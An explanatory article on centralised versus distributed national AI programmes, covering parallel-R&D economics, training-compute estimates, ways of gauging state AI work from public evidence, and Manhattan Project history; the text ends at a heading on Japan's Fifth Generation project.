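# How national AI research is organised: single crash programmes and distributed efforts

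## What makes a national programme centralised or distributed

Governments have funded research in artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, mostly through university grants and company contracts. Many now have national AI programmes with budgets in the billions. A ministry that announces $5 billion for AI may be funding a single laboratory, or several hundred grants to people who have never met. Politicians and commentators often liken national AI programmes to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort that built the atomic bomb. That comparison implies one organisation working towards one goal, which may not be true of a programme made up of separate grants.

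In a centralised programme, a single authority controls most of the money, people, computing power and technical choices. A distributed effort consists of many separately run projects that may share a funder or a name but choose their own methods. Most programmes fall between the two.

A programme's size and urgency are separate from how centralised it is. A crash programme is a state effort to reach one technical goal within a few years, with far more money and urgency than normal research. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked when such a programme could succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. They drew no sharp line, but suggested a crash programme would have ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. They also looked at the atomic bomb and the Apollo Moon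 landings, each of which took about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, or roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. Ordinary big science costs far less. By their figures, the Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build, shared among several countries.

These two measures no longer give similar figures. In 2020, as Levin and Maas noted, no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. Several companies now spend more than that. For a company spending $10 billion a year, ten to a hundred times its budget would be $100 billion to $1 trillion. The share of GDP is therefore the steadier measure, but it leaves out urgency, which Levin and Maas considered essential along with massive funding. The F-35 fighter programme, for example, is very expensive, at a projected $16 billion a year, but it is spread over sixty years and is hardly a crash programme.

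### Six meanings of "centralised"

People who call a programme centralised may be referring to its budget, command, site and staff, compute (the computing power used to train or run AI), technical approach, or secrecy. A government can arrange each of these separately. For example, a research ministry could spend $2 billion over four years on forty university groups. The groups choose their own topics and publish their findings, but they must all do their computing at one new national centre.

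| Dimension | Centralised when | The invented programme |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | One office decides who gets the money | Centralised |
| Command | One director can start, stop and redirect the work | Distributed |
| Site and staff | Researchers work in one place for one employer | Distributed |
| Compute | The chips form one pool that can serve a single large job | Centralised |
| Technical approach | Everyone pursues the same method | Distributed |
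| Secrecy | One authority decides what leaves the programme | Distributed: the groups publish |

Suppose instead that the defence ministry spends the same $2 billion in secret on three companies, each with its own data centre and method, and appoints one general who can cancel any of the contracts. Budget, command and secrecy are centralised, while staff, compute and technical approach are distributed. Both programmes have a single budget, but they are opposites in command, compute and secrecy.

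Writing on AGI projects also describes mixtures of centralised and distributed organisation. Levin and Maas thought that a crash programme for AGI could do without a remote government site, since a state might secretly support private companies working in many places. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, starts from a single project under direct US government control, yet recommends a separate team for each line of safety research, because nobody knows which will yield results. The atomic bomb project is a precedent, as its managers at first backed five methods of making the fissionable material, according to Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011).

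A common budget is the weakest sign of a single project, because nearly everything a government does comes out of a common budget. Stronger signs are that someone has the authority to move people and chips from one line of work to another, and that the chips can work together. Without both, the programme cannot concentrate its effort.

### Forms that a national project can take

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list several ways the United States might establish a national AI project. It could nationalise existing developers, set up an independent project, enter a public-private partnership or lead a coalition. The paper leaves open whether the result would be one very large project or several within one organisation, and the legal form does not determine which.

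Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership of existing companies. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed it for two of the leading American AI companies. In an interview with TIME that autumn, President Trump flatly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. He was more open to buying shares in the same two companies, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The US government had already taken 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. A minority stake of that kind gives the state a share in the profits but does not by itself let officials decide what a company trains.

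A state can also come close to nationalisation without owning anything. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. If the government used those powers to claim most of the necessary chips, nobody outside its project could train the largest models. People disagree about whether the law would allow this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. For reasons like these, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

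The government controls a new state laboratory from the start, but must compete with private firms for staff and computers. In a partnership, it can draw on the companies' existing staff but shares control with them. The usual model for a partnership is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, proposes that the government set definitions, objectives and tests, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, and coordinate the effort.

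In a coalition, several states pool their resources. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, mainly because other states may fear that a purely national project will turn its AI against them. It ranks such a partnership as less secure than a national project but more secure than a corporate one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adds that sharing control would limit the power of any one country.

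All these forms involve the state deeply, but several allow many competing developers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, explicitly distinguishes government involvement from centralisation, noting that a government can be heavily involved through defence contracts and partnerships while many separate projects continue.

### The case for several attempts

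Why would a government want more than one project working on the same problem? The economist Richard Nelson worked out an answer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. If one team succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n teams work independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

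1 − (1 − p)^n

If five teams work independently and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Each additional team raises that chance by less than the one before, so a sixth adds less than seven percentage points and a tenth less than three.

Duplication can even save money. Scherer goes through an example from Nelson's 1961 article, in which an air force wants a new fighter but can't tell in advance which design will be good. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, tests show that the design is good, and finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. An air force that builds one prototype can expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months. If it builds two and develops a good one if there is one, the figures fall to $88 million and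 50.8 months. Further prototypes save more time but raise the cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three is the best number.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, found the case for developing several designs in parallel clearest when the advance sought is large, when nobody can be sure which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. He left out the option of trying designs one after another. Scherer calculates that an air force prepared to build up to three prototypes in sequence, stopping at the first good one, would spend only $80.4 million on average but would wait 65.7 months. Parallel work is mainly a way to save time, which is why it suits a crash programme.

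The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose all five teams build on the same idea, which has a 50% chance of being sound, and that if it is sound, each team has a separate 40% chance of making it work. Each team's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 67% to 46%. If the five teams do exactly the same thing, it falls to 20%. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) notes that basic research sometimes has only one right route. If one of five routes is certain to work and nobody knows which, each has a 20% chance, but a programme that tries all five is certain to succeed.

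Neither central direction nor competition guarantees a variety of approaches. Scherer notes that an organisation running several attempts may favour the same broad approach in all of them. Dasgupta and Maskin show that when the winner takes nearly all of the reward, rivals tend to choose projects that are too similar, because each wants to be the one that succeeds, while society benefits whichever one does. A funder who wants the benefit of the formula should therefore count how many different methods are being tried rather than how many teams are working.

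Splitting a problem among several teams is different from having each team attempt the whole problem. If a goal requires five parts, and each team has an 80% chance of delivering its own part, the chance of getting all five is about 33%. Splitting the work makes it faster, but only if the problem can be divided. Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how readily researchers can break a problem into well-defined pieces and work on them at the same time. They think the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what the pieces were.

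### Why a training run resists division

The formula also assumes that p stays the same however many teams share the money. That is doubtful for large AI models because of how developers make them.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, computers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. The chips must keep combining their adjustments, so developers link thousands of them with very fast connections. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs roughly 10^26 FLOP. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that a 2023 executive order required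 American companies to report plans for training above that size to the government, until the order was reversed in January 2025.

A programme with enough compute for 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year can make one training run of that size or give five rival teams 10^26 each. The teams cannot combine their results afterwards, because each ends up with a separate, smaller model. If the smaller size cuts each team's chance of reaching the goal from 20% to 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%, and the single run is the better choice if its odds are higher than that. If each team's chance stays at 20% despite the smaller size, the single run would need odds above 67%. Dasgupta and Maskin state the general rule that parallel research need not be wasteful unless increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification.

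The strength of those returns for AGI is unsettled. Forethought expects that pooling Western compute would speed up the work, but that more bureaucracy and less innovation could cancel the gain. A middle course, close to Nelson's prototypes, is for several teams to test their methods in small runs, each using perhaps 1% of the compute, before a director gives the whole pool to the most promising one. This requires a single command and a shared pool of compute, with several technical approaches at the start. It also depends on small runs being a good guide to large ones, but Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers.

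### Fine-tuning, running and open-weight models

Most government work with AI involves no large training run. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular use, on a smaller set of data such as a tax office's past correspondence. Fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model above on 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/170,000 of the compute needed to train it. Running a model means having it produce answers with its parameters fixed, which takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. The total becomes very large with enough users, but each user's question can be processed independently, so separate offices can run their own copies without coordinating.

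A country can centralise training and leave the rest of AI development to others. Forethought describes a design in which one project would do only the initial training and safety testing, while many private companies fine-tuned its models and sold access to them.

A government that trains nothing must get its model from somebody else, and the terms of supply matter. With an online service, the model stays on computers that the supplier or its cloud partner controls. The customer sends in questions and receives answers, and the supplier can change the model, withdraw it or restrict its uses. Those restrictions can bind even an army. In February 2026 the US Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force changes to Anthropic's terms of service, and then designated the company a supply chain risk, in a dispute described by jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier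 AI Lab?*

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call such models open source, although the developer may publish neither the training data nor the code. A government that has downloaded one can run it on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the public internet, and can fine-tune it on secret files without sending them outside. The developer cannot switch off or alter that copy, although a licence may still set conditions on its use. But the government has to find its own chips and engineers. It also gets no improvements unless the developer releases a new version or the government's own staff make them, and the weights alone do not give it the data, compute or expertise to train a successor.

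## How to judge the size of state AI work from public evidence

No government publishes a full account of its AI work. Outsiders estimate its size from budgets, electricity use, satellite images, scientific papers and the careers of researchers. Each measures something different, and none directly measures how capable the resulting AI is.

In a December 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, wrote that Americans who think China is winning the AI race often mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and individual examples for the general pattern. They may cite Beijing's policy of treating data as a strategic national asset, although China's industry for producing specialised training data is still at a very early stage. They may point out that China generates about twice as much electricity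 as the United States, although industry uses almost two-thirds of it and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Or they may name two prominent researchers who returned from America, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, although most of their peers stayed in America. The same errors can distort judgements of any country's programme.

### Money announced, appropriated and spent

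The announced budget is usually the easiest figure to find and the least reliable. After the announcement, a legislature appropriates money, which means it permits ministries to spend it, and the ministries eventually pay out some of it. The amounts announced, appropriated and paid out can differ widely.

Suppose a government announces a five-year AI programme worth $5 billion. Private partners have promised $2 billion of that, and another $1.5 billion is a renamed supercomputing budget that already existed. That leaves $1.5 billion of new public money, or $300 million a year. If the ministry is slow to sign contracts, it might spend $180 million in the first year, less than 4% of the announced total. Anyone assessing the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI in science, has to separate new money from old in the same way.

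Budgets can also make a programme look too small. A defence ministry may put secret work under another heading, and a province can support a laboratory with cheap land, electricity or loans that never appear as AI spending. Contract notices are more concrete because they record actual purchases. But an army may not publish its most sensitive ones, which limits what we can learn from the Chinese army's contract data. Project lists can obscure scale because a small trial and a nationwide system can each take up one entry, as in the US government's inventory of its AI uses.

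People may also mistake company spending for state spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites the $500 billion Stargate project as a major capital commitment in discussing whether the growth of AI computing can continue. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, but it was a plan for private investment.

*AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. With annual GDP at somewhat over $31 trillion, that is a rate of roughly $440 billion a year. The share is more than three times what the atomic bomb or Apollo took at its peak, though rival companies are spending the money and no single authority directs it.

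The GDP figure leaves out what American companies build abroad. Their published capital spending includes those projects, but it measures AI spending less precisely because it also covers other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capital cost so far at $6.4 billion. In early 2026, American investors in AI infrastructure were spending that much about every five days.

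### From electricity to computing power

Compute is harder to exaggerate than money because it requires chips, buildings and power. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, after the AI chip Nvidia released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. Epoch AI warns that this unit does not perfectly reflect how different chips perform in real work.

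An analyst who knows only how much electricity a site draws can still estimate the largest model that it could train. Take a data centre of 100 megawatts (MW), which uses about as much power as 80,000 American households. The estimate needs four assumptions:

- Each H100-class chip needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the servers, network and cooling. Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Tennessee, needed about 300 MW for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1.5 kW each, by Pilz and colleagues' estimate.
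- Each chip can perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.
- The chips achieve 40% of that speed on average, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Pilz and colleagues use the same percentage.
- All of them work on a single training run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

The calculation then has two steps:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 70,000 chips

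70,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP

The 100 MW site could therefore pass the former American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks, but even a 90-day run there would be much smaller than the largest training runs known in 2026. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times count, based on Epoch AI's estimates, of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The previous record in Epoch AI's data was about 5 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4. The 90-day run would be about a fifth of the size of GPT-6 Astra's and two-fifths of the size of Grok 4's.

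The GPT-6 Astra estimate can be checked against the hardware used to train the model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, with about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the published estimate.

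The result for the 100 MW site depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the 100 MW example | Size of the training run |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The run lasts 180 days | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| The chips use 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Half the chips answer users' questions instead | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| The site needs 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent | 1.5 × 10^26 |

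The last row comes from Horinger, where Epoch AI estimates that 170 MW, excluding cooling, supports the equivalent of only 81,000 H100s, because Huawei's chips need more power for the same amount of computing. Anyone who assumed Nvidia chips and judged by electricity use alone would overestimate the site's compute by about half. Qian's warning about resources and capabilities therefore applies to the power used by a single site as well as to national power supplies.

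Electricity use also doesn't show what the chips are doing. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could complete more than 20 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A laboratory could use that capacity to train one very large model, run many experiments or serve customers, and its electricity use might be much the same.

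### Satellite images

Horinger also shows how analysts work from satellite images. Epoch AI followed the site from October 2023, when workers began clearing land in three zones. Two zones later had enough cooling equipment for AI chips, but the third did not, so Epoch AI left it out of the estimate.

AI chips give off a lot of heat, so cooling towers are the best outward sign that a building is in use. In June 2025, an image of the first finished building showed coloured smears on some of the fans. Turning fans leave these smears because satellites can record each colour at a slightly different moment. Images from March 2026 showed water vapour above the first building's towers, but a crane still stood over Building 4. By May the crane had finished its work, fans were turning there too, and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August, which brought the estimated computing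 capacity to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

To reach that number, Epoch AI had to combine the images with a model of cooling equipment, Huawei's own disclosures and information about which chips were available. It also reduced its estimate of the buildings' capacity to match a reported occupancy of about 76% for computer racks in the area. For the next building, it started from a local government notice about completion and added three months for installing servers. An error in any of these steps would change the total.

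Horinger, one of China's biggest AI sites, has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In August 2024, the largest site that Epoch AI knew of had 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger had reached the world record of two years before. The record has doubled every seven months since then. At that rate, a year-old figure understates the size of the leading site by a factor of more than three.

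Analysts find large sites more reliably than small ones. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) estimates that its site-by-site data covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. But its researchers looked for the largest sites first, and think they have missed few bigger ones. A state could more easily hide a project in a medium-sized data centre, or in rented space in a commercial one.

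Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips there through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. At that price, $3 billion would buy around 86,000 chips, slightly more than Horinger's capacity.

### Public and private shares of compute

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of some 500 AI supercomputers, which they define as systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. Companies' share of the total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The remainder belonged to joint projects, including company systems that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

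The performance of the leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year during those years, compared with 2.7 for companies' systems. By March 2025, the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

These shares come from a dataset that covers only 10–20% of existing capacity. It probably overstates the public share, because governments are more open about their computers than companies are. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count, also finds that national machines are easy to count, while private fleets are larger but harder to observe. China is a partial exception to this openness. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the continuing version of the dataset, leaves Chinese systems anonymous and rounds their specifications.

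Epoch AI still puts the private share at 80%. A second dataset, which tracks chip purchases instead of individual computers, broadly supports this figure. In it, Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other companies also hold AI compute, so the private share must be higher than 71%.

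Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute shipped since 2022, counted by location, has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A government that wanted a centralised programme on the scale of the leading companies would therefore have to buy, rent or take over those companies' chips, or outspend them on new ones.

However, ownership is an imperfect guide to who uses a computer. Pilz and colleagues note that public bodies can rent private computers through cloud services, and companies also rent from one another. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI. A secret state project could also use a company's data centre without changing the ownership figures.

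### What scientists publish

Papers can show what researchers are working on before anyone builds a large data centre for it. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study that used papers from 2018 to 2022 to examine whether Chinese scientists were actually working towards general AI, as their government said they should in its 2017 AI plan.

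The researchers listed a dozen topics that they considered steps towards general AI, such as memory, reasoning, perception and brain-inspired computing. They searched for these in Chinese and English and found about 500 papers. To find the most promising ones, they gave each paper two points if an expert judged it significant and one point each for a good journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. For papers with three points or more, they searched again under the authors' names. After several more rounds of searching and pruning, they had 850 papers.

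The papers had more than 2,000 authors, and those CSET recorded in detail listed affiliations with 370 Chinese institutions. CSET concluded that China's stated aim was genuine and that the work drew on a broad base of researchers. It also found that the work was strongly concentrated in Beijing, where five institutions accounted for 587 papers, or about 70% of the total. That percentage is probably too high, because 587 is the sum of the five institutions' separate counts, so a paper with authors at two of them is included twice.

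The study is good evidence that such research existed in many places, but poor evidence of how large or advanced it was. The researchers deliberately left out thousands of routine papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, so the 850 papers cannot show what share of Chinese AI research aimed at general AI. They also had no matching set of American papers. Outsiders cannot reproduce the selection because it depended on expert opinion, as CSET acknowledges.

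The choice of topics matters even more. CSET assumed that general AI would come from modelling human cognition. It included large language models but did not focus on them, although they became the basis of the most capable AI systems. A researcher who judged China's progress from the 850 papers could have counted a lot of work on artificial neurons and missed the engineers scaling up language models.

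CSET also warned that countries do not usually share strategic research. Companies are often secretive too. Epoch AI has had to estimate the training compute of some recent models from test scores because the developers disclosed too little.

### When scientists stop publishing

A lack of published papers can be a sign of secret work. The best-known case involves Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. In 1942 he searched foreign journals for new work on fission, the splitting of atoms, and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that these countries must be working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

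He was right about the Americans, who had stopped publishing on purpose. In the spring of 1939, a group of physicists tried to persuade their colleagues to withhold results voluntarily. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and publication continued for about another year. In April 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed about fission, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history of the project.

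Flyorov's inference worked because physicists had been publishing eagerly on fission, so he could notice when the papers stopped. He also had to reject an innocent explanation, since scientists often drop their usual research during a war. Soviet nuclear physics had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to war work, according to The New York Review of Books' review of David Holloway's history, *Stalin and the Bomb*.

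Flerov also could not tell from the missing papers how large any project was. German physicists had stopped publishing too, but Soviet scientists who went to study their bomb project in 1945 found that it had not advanced very far. *Georgy Flerov*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes that mission and adds that Stalin may never have seen Flerov's letter. Even if he did, he also had intelligence reports, including a stolen copy of the British study in which scientists judged an atomic bomb feasible. The Soviet decision to go ahead in 1942 therefore does not show that Stalin's government would have acted on the missing papers alone.

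When researchers stop publishing, it is weaker evidence of a state project in AI today than it was in physics in 1942, when a physicist could think of few other reasons for an entire field to stop. An AI laboratory may stop because it has joined a state project, but it may equally want to keep its methods from competitors.

### Where researchers work

A large project needs staff, and their movements may be visible in job advertisements, conference programmes and the affiliations on papers. If forty specialists leave different universities for one new institute, that is better evidence of a centralised programme than a budget announcement.

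Individual researchers' moves can mislead, as with the returning researchers in Qian's example. Qian cites a study of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. Of these, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. This is much better evidence than a few famous names, but it leaves out everyone who trained in China and stayed there, such as many of the staff of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American observers in early 2025.

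Headcounts can also be a poor guide to capability. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, by Qian's figures, but it was clearly capable of more than that would suggest. Scientists may also hold several posts at once. Among the most prolific authors in CSET's study, Gao Wen was a professor at Peking University and director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, and Wang Feiyue had positions at a civilian institute and at the National University of Defense Technology. An affiliation on a paper does not show which employer directed the work, or how much of a person's time the work took.

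### How much it means to find nothing

An analyst who finds no trace of a secret crash programme in budgets, satellite images, papers and job moves can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how far to lower the estimated chance that one exists. The result depends on how likely such a programme would have been to leave traces.

Say the analyst starts with a 5% chance that there is a secret project. If there is one, it would leave visible signs 90% of the time, and so would stay hidden 10% of the time. If there is none, the analyst certainly finds nothing. The chance that a project exists, given that no signs have appeared, is then

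(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.5%

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 countries in the same position, 50 have a secret project, and five of those hide it successfully. The other 950 have no project. The analyst therefore finds nothing in 955 countries, only five of which have a project.

Now suppose that a project would leave signs only 30% of the time. Thirty-five of the 50 projects would stay hidden, and the chance would fall only from the original 5% to 35 in 985, or about 3.6%.

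Most disagreements about secret projects are therefore about that detection rate, which depends on the kind of project people have in mind. A site with a million chips would be very hard to hide from satellites, so 90% may be reasonable. For a team of fifty fine-tuning an open-weight model in an ordinary office building, even 30% could be too high. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) admitted in an earlier CSET report, *China's Advanced AI Research*, that they might have overlooked an important development in a provincial laboratory. An analyst who finds no signs of a secret project can be fairly confident that there is no giant data centre, but would remain unsure about smaller projects.

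Searching in several ways helps only if the methods fail independently, as with the research teams in Nelson's argument for parallel work. If five independent searches each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden project, all five miss it about 17% of the time, and finding nothing lowers the probability that the project exists from 5% to about 0.9%. But a government that hides its budget will probably also stop its scientists from publishing and put its chips in an ordinary-looking building. If this shared secrecy makes all five searches succeed or fail together, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 3.6%, the same as after a single search.

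Positive signs of a secret project need the same care, because they can have innocent causes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 countries have a secret project, and 90% of those have an unexplained large data centre. Suppose that 10% of the other 950 also have one, because a private company has kept quiet about its plans. An analyst would then find such a site in 45 countries with a project and 95 without. Finding one raises the chance of a secret project from 5% to 32%, so a private company is still the more likely explanation.

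## Three earlier crash programmes: the atomic bomb, Japan's Fifth Generation and US Strategic Computing

Finished programmes are easier to measure than current ones, because historians can read the accounts and interview the people who worked on them. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1946. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to build computers that could reason with knowledge. In 1983, partly in response, the US Defense Department began Strategic Computing, a ten-year attempt to create machine intelligence. All three had central funding and ambitious technical goals, but only the Manhattan Project achieved its main goal.

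### The Manhattan Project

When the US Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942, physicists already understood the basic science. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium atoms. Experiments the next year showed that each split releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235 could explode with the force of thousands of tons of dynamite. The true minimum was higher, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb. By 1941, scientists in California had made plutonium, a new element, and found that neutrons could split it too.

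The hard part was making enough of either material. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry can't separate the two. The project built plants for four methods:

- **Electromagnetic separation:** a magnet bends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms curve more tightly and land in a separate collector.
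- **Gaseous diffusion:** pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily.
- **Thermal diffusion:** a liquid uranium compound fills the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter molecules drift towards the hot side.
- **Plutonium production:** a nuclear reactor turns some uranium-238 into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can then extract it.

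Gaseous diffusion is a good example of how much engineering remained. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238. At the same temperature, the lighter molecules move faster by a factor of

√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

One barrier can therefore raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. The ratio is more than 1,200 times higher in 90% uranium-235 than in natural uranium, so enriching the gas to that level takes more than 1,600 barriers in a row. Physicists could calculate this before anyone had made a suitable barrier. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was the largest building in the world when it was built in 1944, and more than 25,000 people worked on its construction at the peak.

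Nobody knew in advance which method would produce enough material in time. According to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a study for the US Congress, the project made both uranium-235 and plutonium because of this uncertainty. The managers also backed a centrifuge at first but dropped it in late 1942. In 1944 they added thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been developing. Nelson's formula for parallel attempts applies quite well here, because the methods relied on different physical effects and could fail for different reasons.

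The three ways of enriching uranium then became stages of a single process. By 1945, uranium went from the thermal diffusion plant, which enriched it slightly, to the gaseous diffusion plant and then to the electromagnetic plant. This was much easier under one command, because three companies competing to finish first would have had little reason to give one another partly enriched uranium.

Leslie Groves, a general in the Army Corps of Engineers, commanded the atomic bomb project from September 1942 until the end of 1946. He answered to the Secretary of War and a small committee, and through them to President Roosevelt. Under Groves, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs.

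Oppenheimer's authority mattered in the summer of 1944, when Los Alamos had to abandon its planned plutonium bomb. The bomb was designed to work like a gun, firing one piece of plutonium into another, but plutonium from reactors underwent so much spontaneous fission that it would have gone off too early. Oppenheimer gave up the design and within weeks reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. A year later, an implosion bomb worked in the first nuclear test.

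The project's sites and staff were much less centralised than its command. The main sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford were far apart. The University of California operated Los Alamos, and industrial companies built and ran the plants. At its peak the project employed nearly 130,000 people, most of them in construction and production. More than 90% of the money went on factories and fissionable material. Los Alamos's budget was about $58 million, less than 3% of the total.

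Stine puts the total cost of the atomic bomb project at $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million, although that estimate covered only the years to 1944. Congress could not check the spending. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked about the project, and in February 1944 the leaders of Congress agreed to pay for it without knowing what it was.

Stine compares the project with the Apollo Moon programme and with federal research on energy technology, which grew rapidly after the oil crisis of 1973:

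| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1974–2008 |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of US GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Apollo took the same share of GDP as the bomb but more than twice the share of federal spending, because the federal budget was so large during the war. Energy research cost more in total than either, but the government spread the money over 35 years.

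### Japan's Fifth Generation

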